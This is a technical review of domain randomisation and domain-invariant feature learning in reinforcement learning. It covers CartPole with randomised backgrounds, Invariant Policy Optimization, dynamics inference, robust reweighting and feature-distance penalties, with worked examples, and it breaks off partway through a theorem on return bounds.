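# Learning domain-invariant features in reinforcement learning under domain randomisation

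## What domain randomisation does and why invariant features were proposed

Domain randomisation trains robot controllers and other decision-making programs in simulation. The designer varies the simulated world between practice runs, changing colours, textures, lighting, friction or mass, hoping that the real world will turn out to be one more variation. Roboticists use it widely, but it can slow learning, and the resulting program may act differently in one variation than in another. Researchers proposed domain-invariant features to address both problems. They train the program to keep its internal description of its surroundings the same when something irrelevant, such as the colour of a wall, changes.

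### A cart, a pole and a coloured background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In a standard exercise called CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right at every time step to keep a pole on it from falling. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays upright. An attempt, or episode, lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the pole tips too far. *Robust Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) uses a visual version in which the agent receives only images and the background colour can change between episodes.

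In this environment, the state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The observation is what the agent receives, here an image. A single frame shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so Slaoui and colleagues stacked three successive frames into each observation.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for turning an observation into probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

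r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Published scores usually leave out the discount, so a perfect CartPole score is 200. A value function gives the agent's expected return from a given state if it follows its policy. The Q-function does the same for a given state and first action, and a Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Slaoui and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on the visual task.

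An encoder in the agent's neural network turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, and the remaining layers use these to compute action probabilities or values. Where the encoder ends is partly a matter of choice. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate module with 50 outputs as the encoder, while Slaoui and colleagues count everything up to the last hidden layer.

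### Drawing a new domain for every episode

A domain is one version of the environment, specified by a setting of parameters ξ. For the coloured background, ξ consists of the red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1. The randomisation range is the set of values that training may use. Slaoui and colleagues tried a small range, with all three values at 0.5 or above (an eighth of all colours), and a big range that restricted only green (half of all colours). *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which the designer gives each parameter an interval. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a value uniformly from each interval and builds the corresponding environment for the agent to train in.

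If J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in domain ξ, the objective is

maximise over π: E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from the randomisation range.

The domain randomisation objective is an average over domains, so it does not penalise uneven performance. Suppose one CartPole policy scores 200 on nine-tenths of the colours and 20 on the rest, while another scores 180 on every colour. Their averages are 182 and 180, so the objective ranks the first policy higher even though it nearly always drops the pole on a tenth of the colours.

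Domain randomisation became popular through Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained an object detector, without reinforcement learning, on crude simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, with no real images in its training for this task. In most of their experiments the network was pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of real photographs, but starting from random weights worked as well in most cases. They hoped that, with enough variety in simulation, reality would look like just another variation. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) expresses this as the condition that the parameters of the real world must have a non-zero probability under the randomisation.

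Tobin and colleagues used visual randomisation, which changes only what the agent observes. Dynamics randomisation changes how the environment responds to actions. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised 95 parameters for a robot arm that pushes a puck, including masses, friction and the delay between actions. For CartPole, Packer and colleagues varied the strength of the push from 5 to 15 (the default is 10), along with the length and mass of the pole.

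Background colour is a nuisance parameter, which means it varies between domains without changing which action is best. The best push for a cart is the same whether the background is red or blue. If the cart responds half as strongly, however, the best push may well be different, and an agent that ignored the difference would do worse. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore gave their policy a memory from which it could infer the dynamics.

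### One hidden world behind many pictures

The formal model for the visual case is the block MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, and consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a block MDP, the state s is hidden from the agent, which receives an observation x that an emission function q produces from s. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses a multi-domain version in which all domains share the same hidden states, actions, transitions and rewards, but each domain has its own emission function. Its example is a robot that washes dishes, where new wallpaper in the kitchen changes every image the robot sees but doesn't change the task.

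The model also requires that two different states never produce the same observation, even in different domains. The coloured CartPole meets this requirement only while the pole is visible. If the background were exactly the pole's colour, many states would look the same, and no encoder could tell them apart.

When the requirement holds, an ideal encoder exists that maps every picture back to its hidden state. Its features leave out the background but keep everything relevant to the task, including information that the current reward doesn't depend on. Zhang and colleagues point out that in CartPole the position and angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires the two velocities. An encoder that discarded motion along with colour would be useless for balancing the pole.

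A few training domains may not be enough to find the ideal encoder, even though it exists, because a new domain could scramble the pixels in a way that could not be predicted from the earlier ones. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) states that generalising to new environments can be impossible unless the emission functions share some further structure.

### Slow learning and uneven behaviour

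The clearest example of how randomisation lengthens training is a robot hand that OpenAI trained to rotate a block. According to *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience in a plain simulation, and reaching the same performance with full randomisation took about 100 years. But on the physical hand, the fully randomised policy managed a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, against 0 for the policy trained without randomisation. Mehta and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that the experience needed grows exponentially with the number of randomised parameters, but five training set-ups with one run each are too little evidence for that. Most of the extra time also went into learning to cope with varied physics, and making features ignore the variation is not an obvious remedy for that.

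The evidence on purely visual variation comes from smaller tasks. On the coloured CartPole, Slaoui and colleagues found that an agent trained with domain randomisation learned more slowly than one trained on a white background when the randomisation range was small, and reached worse scores when it was large. In a car-racing game with backgrounds drawn from the whole colour cube, the randomised agent did not learn a successful policy in the training time allowed, although an agent trained on the original background did.

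Widening the randomisation range does not reliably improve transfer either. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks at five levels of dynamics randomisation, from none to a range in which masses varied from 0.5 to 1.8 times normal. A narrow range often beat no randomisation when the test conditions were close to normal, but widening it could undo part of the gain. Too little variation also hurts performance. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking robot missed its target forward speed by 0.20 m/s with a tuned range, 0.27 m/s with a wide one and 0.35 m/s with a narrow one. One reason wide ranges reduce precision is that a policy may learn actions that are safe under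 all the dynamics it was trained on, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, and then move cautiously even on a normal robot.

The complaint about uneven behaviour goes back to Mehta and colleagues, who randomised dynamics. Their clearest example is a simulated spacecraft that must land softly. They varied the strength of its main engine from 8 to 20, with 13 as the default. An agent trained uniformly over the whole range landed well at high strengths and failed at low ones. Although weak engines make the task harder, uniform training had missed a more even policy, since an agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better when tested over the full range.

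In a puck-pushing task, Mehta and colleagues saw the agent trained on uniformly sampled domains lose good behaviour it had learned early on. On a robot arm with eight randomised parameters, its results varied widely. This variation was between repeated trials in one difficult setting, not between domains, although later papers tend to cite both as "high variance". Mehta and colleagues blamed uniform sampling, which they argued wastes training on easy domains and harmfully mixes easy and hard ones. They instead chose domains where the agent behaves most differently from how it behaves in the default domain, a method that doesn't require invariant features.

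Slaoui and colleagues made the same criticism of visual randomisation, where uneven performance is more surprising. The underlying task is the same for every colour, so the best attainable return is too, and any unevenness comes from the learner. They describe two ways this can happen. First, a task may have several equally good solutions, and the agent may learn a different one for each domain. In a three-by-three grid with two optimal routes to the goal, a randomised agent regularly took one route under one value of an irrelevant number and the other route under the other value. Second, the correct values in Q-learning do not depend on colour, but a network only approximates them, and its errors can differ by colour. On the coloured CartPole, the randomised agent's scores varied strongly across backgrounds, though the published map of scores comes from a single training run. The agent's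 features for identical states on pink and on green formed separate clusters, so the network had in effect learned the task once for each colour.

### From equal features to equal returns

Invariant features were proposed as a remedy because the policy computes its action probabilities only from the features, so two pictures of the same state that produce the same features must also produce the same action probabilities. In a block MDP, the hidden transitions and rewards are also the same across domains, so the agent passes through the same states with the same probabilities in both domains and collects the same return on average. Slaoui and colleagues pursue this invariance by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the distance between the features of one state under two colours. They hope the agent will learn faster because it acts only on a white background. Li and colleagues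 also expect features free of background information to carry over to backgrounds the agent has never seen.

Real networks make the features only approximately equal, which weakens the argument. If the Q-values for "left" and "right" are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the features can reverse the choice. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) train large robot models that take images and written instructions. For this reason, they warn that invariant features do not guarantee the desired behaviour, and they constrain the action probabilities instead.

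Claims about these methods often conflate three properties: that the features are invariant, that the return is equal across domains, and that the return is high across domains. An encoder that outputs the same 50 numbers for every image produces perfectly invariant features. An agent using them to balance a pole cannot distinguish a left lean from a right lean, so the pole soon falls whatever the background, and the returns are equal but low. The gap between training and test performance, a common measure in the field, has a similar limitation. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

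High returns do not require invariant features. The agent that took two different routes through the grid solved it either way. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a finding by Lei and colleagues that the best policies trained on both simulated and real data can still distinguish the two kinds of input. They attribute this to a balance between some alignment, which lets knowledge transfer between domains, and some separation, which lets the policy apply the right dynamics to each. Invariant features also do not guarantee equal returns when the dynamics change, because the same push no longer has the same effect. Checking that a policy is robust, meaning that its return stays high across the domains of interest, therefore requires measuring the return in each domain, not just plotting how much the features overlap.

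Where the test domains lie also matters. Interpolation means testing inside the range used in training, and extrapolation means testing outside it. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that with several parameters, a test can be both at once. For example, dark grey's red and blue values fall inside the big colour range that Slaoui and colleagues used for training, but its green value falls below it. Both their randomised agent and the one with the feature penalty did poorly on dark greys.

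Packer and colleagues measured the difference for dynamics over six tasks. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, succeeded in 70.57% of episodes when training and test settings came from the same range, and scored 48.37% on the extrapolation measure. The second figure averages three mismatches, and in two of them the agent had trained only on the default setting, so the gap between the figures overstates the drop caused by leaving a training range. Performance also does not always drop sharply at the edge of the range. On a task in which a robot finger spins an object, Hamed and colleagues found that agents trained with narrow randomisation did well in test settings outside their training range, and that agents trained on wider ranges covering those settings did not consistently do better.

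## Deciding which variations the agent should ignore

An invariance penalty can remove a parameter the agent needs as easily as one it doesn't, so before choosing a method, the designer has to decide which parameters the features should leave out.

### A test for each parameter

A designer can test whether the agent should ignore a parameter by changing that parameter alone and checking whether the best action changes. If the best action stays the same in every state the agent may meet, the parameter is a nuisance parameter and the features can leave it out. If it changes in some states, an agent that ignores the parameter will lose reward there, unless something else it observes gives the same information.

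In a simple example, an agent sees a target x and a background colour at each step, then chooses a number a and receives the reward −(a − x)². The best action is a = x on every background, so features that keep x and drop the colour do not lower the maximum reward the agent can earn.

Now let the reward be −(a − μ)², where μ is the friction of the floor. Friction is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance and stays the same for a whole episode. The best action is 0.5 in one domain and 1.5 in the other. An agent that ignores friction has to play the same a in both, and its average reward per step is

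−½(a − 0.5)² − ½(a − 1.5)² = −(a − 1)² − 0.25.

The best it can do is play a = 1, which loses 0.25 per step compared with an agent that knows the friction.

The loss of 0.25 is the variance of μ, so the loss from ignoring friction depends on how widely friction varies. If μ were 0.9 or 1.1, the loss would be only 0.01 per step, which a designer might accept to get a simpler agent. Measuring the real system first can narrow the range. *Physical AI* describes a common approach in which engineers estimate the main physical parameters from real-robot data, then randomise only over the remaining uncertainty.

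*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an upper bound on the difference between an agent's average return in its training levels and its average return over all levels. For a given number of training levels, the bound shrinks as the policy's features carry less information about which training level the agent is in. The bound limits only the difference in returns, so it does not show that removing everything that differs between domains gives a high return. For example, the agent that always plays 1 gets the same return at low and high friction, but it loses 0.25 per step in each.

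The agent may also need information about things it cannot influence. A self-driving car has no influence on a traffic light, but the best action is different on red and on green. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) discusses methods that learn features by predicting which action led from one state to another. Given data with enough coverage, these methods are guaranteed to learn features that ignore everything outside the agent's control, which would include the traffic light.

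### Invariant Policy Optimization

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, give a formal version of the test. They split the agent into a feature map Φ, which turns observations into features, and an action-predictor π, which turns features into actions. With n training domains, and Rᵈ for the expected total reward in domain d, the problem is to

maximise over Φ and π: R¹(π∘Φ) + … + Rⁿ(π∘Φ),

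subject to the condition that, in every training domain d, no other action-predictor using the same features would earn more than π.

The condition requires a single action-predictor to be optimal in every training domain. In the colour example, features that keep only x satisfy it, because a = x is the best rule on every background. In the friction example, features without μ fail, because the best action is 0.5 in one domain and 1.5 in the other. Features that include a good estimate of friction satisfy the condition, because using that estimate as the action is optimal in both domains. The condition therefore allows features to differ between domains when the right action differs, whereas a penalty on every difference between features would not.

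However, features that contain both x and the colour also satisfy the condition, because a = x is still the best rule. An action-predictor that has learned one rule for red backgrounds and a separate, equally good rule for green ones satisfies it too, and the condition does not determine what such an agent does on grey backgrounds. Sonar and colleagues leave formal guarantees for new domains to future work.

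The problem is hard to solve directly, so they adapt a game that Ahuja and colleagues devised for supervised learning. Each training domain gets its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of the policies' outputs. For discrete actions, these outputs are the scores that determine the action probabilities, and for continuous actions, they are the means and standard deviations of the action distributions. The algorithm updates the policies in turn. To update the red domain's policy, it holds the other policies fixed and adjusts the red one to raise the reward that the averaged policy earns in the red domain. An equilibrium is a point at which changing one domain's policy alone cannot raise the reward in that domain. Under some technical assumptions, the equilibria of this game are exactly the invariant policies.

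In the colour example, the first update sets the average to x, and the game ends because no other domain can gain by changing its policy. In the friction example, the policies keep drifting apart because no invariant policy exists. Suppose both policies start at 1. The low-friction policy moves to 0, bringing the average to 0.5. The high-friction policy then moves to 3, bringing the average to 1.5, and the next moves are to −2 and 5. If actions must lie between 0 and 2, the policies stop at opposite limits and average to 1, the same compromise as before. Domain policies that pull steadily apart in training may therefore indicate that the parameter is not a nuisance parameter.

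The theory includes a learned feature map Φ, but the published algorithm fixes Φ to the identity, so the "features" are the raw observations. Sonar and colleagues found no added benefit from also updating Φ. Their experiments therefore test invariant action prediction and do not provide evidence about learned invariant features.

Invariant Policy Optimization made its clearest gain in a linear control problem with distracting observations. The state consists of 20 numbers, and the agent is penalised for letting them stray from zero and for acting forcefully. It observes 20 numbers from which it could recover the state in any domain, along with 1,000 distractors, which are mixtures of the same state that differ between domains. A policy can use the distractors in training, but relying on them leads to poor actions in a new domain. After training in two domains, the penalty in a new domain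 was 97.7 ± 5.4 with ordinary gradient descent and 78.8 ± 3.5 with Invariant Policy Optimization (mean ± standard deviation over 10 training runs with different random seeds). A policy with direct access to the state had a penalty of 32.1, so the method closed a little under a third of the gap between gradient descent and that policy.

Extra training domains helped just as much in that problem. Gradient descent with five domains reached a cost of 78.6, about the same as Invariant Policy Optimization with two. With ten domains, the costs were 68.8 ± 3.9 for gradient descent and 43.2 ± 1.1 for Invariant Policy Optimization. A stronger baseline, which writes the linear policy as a product of two larger matrices, had a cost of 86.2 ± 3.0 with two domains. With only 100 distractors, this baseline had a lower cost than Invariant Policy Optimization (50.9 ± 1.4 versus 56.5 ± 2.2).

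In the coloured-key task, an agent in a small grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Sonar and colleagues trained on 48 grids, half with red keys and half with green, and tested with grey keys. The observation encodes colour as an integer (red is 0, green 1 and grey 5), so grey lies well outside the training range. PPO and Invariant Policy Optimization both earned 0.94 on the training colours. On grey, PPO earned 0.80 ± 0.12 and Invariant Policy Optimization 0.85 ± 0.03, over 10 seeds. The difference in means is only about 1.3 standard errors. The smaller spread is more interesting because it suggests that fewer training runs went badly wrong.

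The third task was to open doors with a hook. Hinge friction was 0.0 or 0.1 on the training doors and ranged from 1.1 to 1.5 on the test doors. At 1.1, PPO opened 96.6% of doors and Invariant Policy Optimization opened 99.0%. At 1.5, the rates were 78.2% and 81.0%, with standard deviations of 13.7 and 12.6 points over five seeds. With that much spread, the 2.8-point difference is little evidence that Invariant Policy Optimization is better.

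In the door-opening task, PPO learned to push with the outside of the hook in three of the five runs, which works when the hinge is loose but is less reliable when it is stiff. It hooked the handle in one run and mixed the two techniques in another. Invariant Policy Optimization hooked the handle in all five runs. Hinge friction surely changes the best force to apply, but hooking the handle works on both loose and stiff doors, and the agent can learn to do it without knowing the friction.

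### Ignoring the physics or inferring it

An agent with a memory can instead infer the friction from its rewards. Suppose the agent in the friction example sees its reward after every step. If it plays 1, it gets −0.25 under either friction, so it can't tell which one it faces. If it plays 1.1, it gets −0.36 under low friction and −0.16 under high friction, so it can infer μ and play optimally for the rest of the episode. Its total loss over 100 steps is then 0.26 on average, compared with 25 for an agent that ignores friction.

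Peng and colleagues built such a memory into the policy for their puck-pushing robot arm. One branch of the network contains LSTM units, which carry information from one time step to the next. It receives the current state and the previous action, from which it can infer how the arm and puck respond. Another branch receives the current state and the target position. They kept the target out of the memory branch because it contains no information about the dynamics. In training, the value function also received the true physical parameters from the simulator. The policy never received these parameters, so it could run on a real robot, where they are unknown.

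On the real arm, this policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A memoryless policy trained with the same randomisation succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and one that also received the eight previous states and actions succeeded in 70% of 20. A memoryless policy trained without randomisation failed all 10 of its trials. The trials were few, and in simulation the memory made less difference (91% against 83% without it). However, the policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change that the simulator had not modelled.

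The policy with memory still needed randomisation. When Peng and colleagues kept the delay between actions fixed in training, its success rate on the real arm fell to 29%. When they fixed the puck's friction instead, it fell to 48%.

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance an agent loses by ignoring particular parameters. They trained agents to swing up a simulated pendulum while varying gravity, length and mass from 0.1 to 2 times their standard values. One agent received the true values, another received no information about them, and others estimated what they needed from recent experience. The table gives average returns over 10 training runs, where closer to zero is better. The estimating agent in the last column used a transformer trained with the policy's own loss.

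| What varies | Agent given the true values | Agent that ignores them | Agent that estimates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | −280 | −355 | −318 |
| Length | −160 | −348 | −221 |
| Mass | −148 | −175 | −165 |
| All three | −384 | −575 | −382 |

Ignoring length lowered the score by 188 points, while ignoring mass lowered it by only 27. Anyone with a simulator can make the same comparison before adding an invariance penalty, by training one agent with the parameter as an extra input and another without it. A large gap means that the parameter matters for control. A small gap is weaker evidence that the parameter doesn't matter, since the agent with the extra input may have failed to learn to use it.

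An agent can perform worse with a poor estimate than with none. One estimator that Iannotta and colleagues tested processed each recent transition separately and averaged the results. When only mass varied and the estimator learned to predict its true value, the agent scored −374 on average, compared with −175 for the agent that ignored mass.

They also trained policies in simulation for a real robot arm to push a box, and tested them on boxes of different weights and surfaces of different roughness. Each policy ran 60 trials, and the figures are averages over three training runs. The policy that ignored the physics succeeded in 69% of trials, and one that used an estimator trained to predict the next state succeeded in 78%. When the box's centre of mass varied too, these rates fell to 32% and 48%. In this harder version, an estimator trained to output the physical parameters did not help.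 The policy using it succeeded in 33% of trials and had a slightly lower return than the policy that ignored the physics.

Sometimes the agent has no time to infer which domain it is in, because the episode is short or the first mistake ends it. Robust optimisation is then one way to choose a compromise between domains. Suppose friction is 0.5 in 90% of episodes and 1.5 in the rest, and the agent's loss per step is the squared difference between its action and the friction. An agent that ignores friction and maximises its average reward chooses the action 0.6. It loses 0.01 per step in the common domain and 0.81 in the rare one, or 0.09 on average. An agent that maximises its worst-case reward chooses 1 and loses 0.25 in both domains, nearly three times the first agent's average loss.

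Full worst-case training can make an agent too cautious. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, look for a middle course with a method called RAPO. It gives more weight to domains in which the policy does badly, according to

weight of domain k ∝ ρₖ · exp(−βhₖ),

where ρₖ is the domain's original weight, hₖ is the estimated value of the policy there, and β ≥ 0 sets how strongly to favour hard domains. For the agent that plays 0.6, taking the one-step reward as the value and β = 2 would raise the weight of the rare friction from 10% to about 35%. RAPO chooses β so that the weights stay within a set distance of the originals. It also includes a second network that shifts the training targets towards the worse of the possible next states, again within a limit.

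Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable. The training range included loads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The hardest test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and disturbances up to twice as strong. In that test, RAPO's average tracking error was 9.4 cm, against 14.6 cm for PPO with domain randomisation. Inside the training range, the two methods' errors were nearly the same (7.6 cm and 7.8 cm). These averages exclude flights that crashed. RAPO had no crashes, while PPO with randomisation crashed 12% of the time. Kim and Sreenath say that these rates come from 20 episodes, but 12% of 20 is not a whole number, so the exact sample is unclear. Zero crashes in 20 flights would still be compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

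RAPO reweights the training domains but does not constrain the features. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) argue that worst-case training can focus on whichever training setting has the greatest loss, even if what makes that setting unusual is irrelevant to the task, and that invariance could avoid this. They also cite a result by Arjovsky and colleagues that worst-case training generalises only to mixtures of the training settings. Their method applies the invariance principle to reward functions learned from several experts' demonstrations, so its results provide little evidence about invariant features in a policy.

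A simpler approach is to distort what the agent observes. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this mainly with images, passing them through a randomly redrawn network layer that changes colours and textures. In an appendix, they tried a version on agents that receive positions and velocities instead. They multiplied each input number by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, redrawn at every training iteration. In CartPole, they trained on the default dynamics and tested with push strengths, pole lengths and masses well above or below the default. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, they trained with a mass setting from 1 to 5 and tested from 6 to 8. Over three runs, the distortion improved performance under the unseen dynamics on both tasks and did little harm under the familiar ones.

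Mass and force may not be nuisance parameters in these tasks, despite this result. Rescaling changes how far the pole seems to lean but never the direction, and direction matters most when the only actions are left and right. The agent probably learned a rule that depends less on exact magnitudes and so tolerates a range of dynamics. Lee and colleagues did not compare this agent with one that infers the dynamics, so the experiment doesn't show how much return the rule loses.

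### Features that keep the physics that matters

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 constrain an agent's features when the dynamics vary, generally to remove irrelevant variation while keeping the differences that require different actions.

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests why estimating physical parameters can be the wrong goal. A heavier load and higher friction both make a robot harder to accelerate. If the same action is right in both cases, an estimator trained to tell mass from friction has to learn a distinction that the policy doesn't need. For the test, a parameter matters through its effect on the best action.

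Xu and colleagues use an encoder that reads a short window of recent states and actions. They train it with a contrastive loss that pulls together the features of windows recorded under the same physical settings, which removes details that vary within a domain. The loss also pushes apart the features of windows recorded under different settings, so that the domains remain distinguishable. They point out that without this second part, the encoder could satisfy the loss by giving every window the same features. The method needs to know which windows share their settings, but not what the settings are.

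Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking robots. With physical settings within the training range, it scored 4,884 on a two-legged walker, against 3,170 for plain domain randomisation and 3,194 for a method that estimates a compressed version of the true parameters. On the HalfCheetah robot it scored 5,799, which beat randomisation (4,266) but not the parameter estimator (6,636). They suspect that their loss makes the features change too smoothly for a fast gait that depends on sudden, large forces.

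Their results outside the training conditions were also mixed. With joint damping at 2.2 times normal, the walker scored 5,349, against 4,651 with plain randomisation. But when one motor of a four-legged robot failed partway through an episode, plain randomisation scored higher, 1,533 to 1,003. Another experiment supports the idea that features can capture effects rather than named parameters. Xu and colleagues trained an encoder with varying mass and fixed damping. In testing, it still arranged different levels of damping in order, apparently because mass and damping both resist motion.

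Features may not need to capture every detail of the dynamics. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), each environment has a hidden mode with two possible values, along with finer variation within each mode. In one of the three environments, returns stopped improving once the features reliably identified the mode, even though the features captured more of the finer variation as training continued. A designer could in principle make such features ignore the finer variation without lowering returns, provided that they still identify the mode.

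Time scale can also help to separate useful information from noise. Mass and friction usually stay the same during an episode, while many other influences on the robot's motion are temporary. *DADP* (2026) therefore trains its features on a stretch of experience from some time before the step they help to predict. By that step, the temporary influences have mostly faded, but the lasting properties of the domain are still informative. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) also keeps the physics as an input to the policy. It trains the policy in 1,000 randomised simulations with a compressed code for the physical parameters, then freezes it and adjusts the code on the real robot.

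*BIFROST* (2026) comes closest to removing the dynamics from the features. Its encoder learns from paired data to map behaviourally equivalent histories from two domains to the same features. The method then freezes the encoder and trains a policy in only one of the domains, so the policy never receives domain-specific features of either the images or the dynamics. Whether this works depends on which histories count as equivalent. If the robot in the other domain needs a harder push, matching its history to an easier case from the training domain would make the policy push too weakly.

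Making all of an agent's inputs domain-invariant can erase information about the task. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) gives an example from transferring a policy between two computer network simulators. Its method trains an encoder to produce features from which a second network cannot predict which simulator an observation came from. Passing the inputs that identify the agent's goal through this encoder weakened the goal signal. These inputs already meant the same thing in both simulators, so they didn't need to be aligned. The final version passes them around the encoder and aligns only the inputs that differ between simulators.

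### When colour carries information

Visual parameters need the same test as physical ones. In the grids that Sonar and colleagues used, a key of any colour opens the door, so the key's colour is a nuisance parameter. In a puzzle where each key opens only the door of its own colour, the agent needs the key's colour to choose which key to fetch.

Lee and colleagues examined a task of this sort in another appendix. They modified CoinRun, a platform game, so that the agent had to collect a good coin (gold, for example) and avoid a bad one (silver). They trained the agent on a single map with their colour-changing layer and tested it on new backgrounds, where it did well and clearly outperformed plain PPO.

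The map never changed, so each coin was always in the same place, and Lee and colleagues explain that the agent could use location to tell the coins apart. The result therefore does not establish that an agent can learn from colour while its training randomises colour. A stricter test would swap the two coins, because an agent that had learned only their locations would then collect the wrong one.

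They acknowledge that their method would fail if good and bad objects had the same shape and differed only in colour. Suppose that a gold coin gives a reward of 1, a silver coin gives a reward of -1, and the two lie in random places. An agent that sees their true colours can earn 1 every time. If the simulator instead gives each coin a random colour in every episode, the image no longer shows which coin is which, and an agent that picks one earns 0 on average, whatever its encoder or training method.

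Colour randomisation makes a task unsolvable when the best action depends on colour and, after randomisation, nothing else the agent observes or remembers reveals the original colour. The effect depends on what is recoloured. Changing only the background leaves coins recognisable. Lee and colleagues apply one random transformation to the whole image, and they expect a puzzle that involves matching keys to doors by colour to remain solvable, because a key and a door of the same colour still match afterwards. Recolouring each object separately would break the match.

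For extreme cases, Lee and colleagues suggest showing the agent more unaltered images in training. The agent could then learn what the colours mean from those images, but the coin experiment does not show whether this works, because the agent could solve the task using location alone. An invariance penalty would also work against this learning. If recolouring makes a gold coin look silver, the penalty pulls the features of the original and recoloured images together, even though the first shows a coin to collect and the second looks like a coin to avoid. It is safer to recolour only walls, floors and other surfaces whose colour never changes the best action.

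## Penalising the distance between features of paired observations

Once the designer knows which parameters the agent should ignore, the most direct way to remove them from its features is to train the encoder on paired observations, which show the same state in different domains. For example, a simulator can draw the cart and pole on a white background, then draw them in the same position on a pink one. Any difference between the features of the two images comes from the background, so training can penalise that difference.

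Slaoui and colleagues built their method for domain randomisation on this idea. The method extends earlier work outside reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make similar predictions for an image and an altered copy of it. Other researchers had already made the features of simulated and real images more similar for robots, but their methods need data from the domain where the robot will work. Slaoui and colleagues' method needs only a range of domains, which they hope will include that one.

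### The loss and the training procedure

The agent minimises

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ · E‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖².

θ is the network's weights, L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and f is the encoder. The observation s comes from the reference domain, the single variation in which the agent acts, and φ(s) shows the same state after a randomly drawn change, such as a new background colour. E is an average over the states the agent visits and the possible changes. The second term is the invariance penalty, and λ sets its strength relative to the first term.

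Suppose the encoder outputs only two numbers, (2, 1) on white and (2.5, 0) on pink. The squared distance is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, so with λ = 10 this pair contributes 12.5 to the loss.

For a Q-learning agent, training goes as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws one randomisation, for example a pink background.
2. The agent chooses its actions from the reference image, apart from occasional random actions for exploration.
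3. After each action, the simulator renders the new state on both white and pink. The agent stores both images in its memory, along with the action and the reward.
4. The agent draws a batch of stored steps. They come from many episodes, so the batch usually contains many colours.
5. The agent computes the Q-target, the value estimate towards which it trains, from the reference images alone. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error in its Q-values plus λ times the feature distance.

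The pink images therefore affect learning only through the penalty and are not used to choose actions or compute Q-targets. Slaoui and colleagues also give a version for policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust action probabilities directly. This version trains on experience gathered in the reference domain and adds the same penalty.

The method needs a simulator that can render the same state under two settings, or an image transformation that changes only what the agent should ignore. To get a true pair on a physical robot, someone would have to change the surroundings, for example by repainting a wall, and put everything back exactly where it was. Engineers can alter recorded images instead, but the features then become invariant only to the kinds of change that the alteration imitates. Each pair also requires an extra rendering, extra storage and a second pass through the encoder, which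 comparisons by number of training steps don't count.

The randomisation range should exclude changes that hide the state. If a sampled background had exactly the pole's colour, the pole would be invisible against it, and the encoder could reduce the penalty only by keeping less information about the pole in the features of the first image.

### A bound on the gap between returns

Slaoui and colleagues support the method with a theorem that bounds how much a policy's return can change when only its observations change. They measure the difference between two sets of action probabilities by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. If a policy pushes left with probability 0.50 on white and 0.52 on pink, the distance is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02.

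The policy's Lipschitz constant K over a set of randomisations is the largest value, over all states s and all pairs of randomisations φ₁ and φ₂, of

D_TV(π(·|φ₁(s)), π(·|φ₂(s))) / |φ₁(s) − φ₂(s)|.

The numerator is the total variation distance between the action probabilities, and the denominator is the distance between the two images. A small K means the action probabilities change little relative to how much a change of background alters the image. If ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ is the largest distance between the two domains' images of any one state, the action probabilities in any state differ between the domains by at most δ = K‖φ₁ − φ₂‖.

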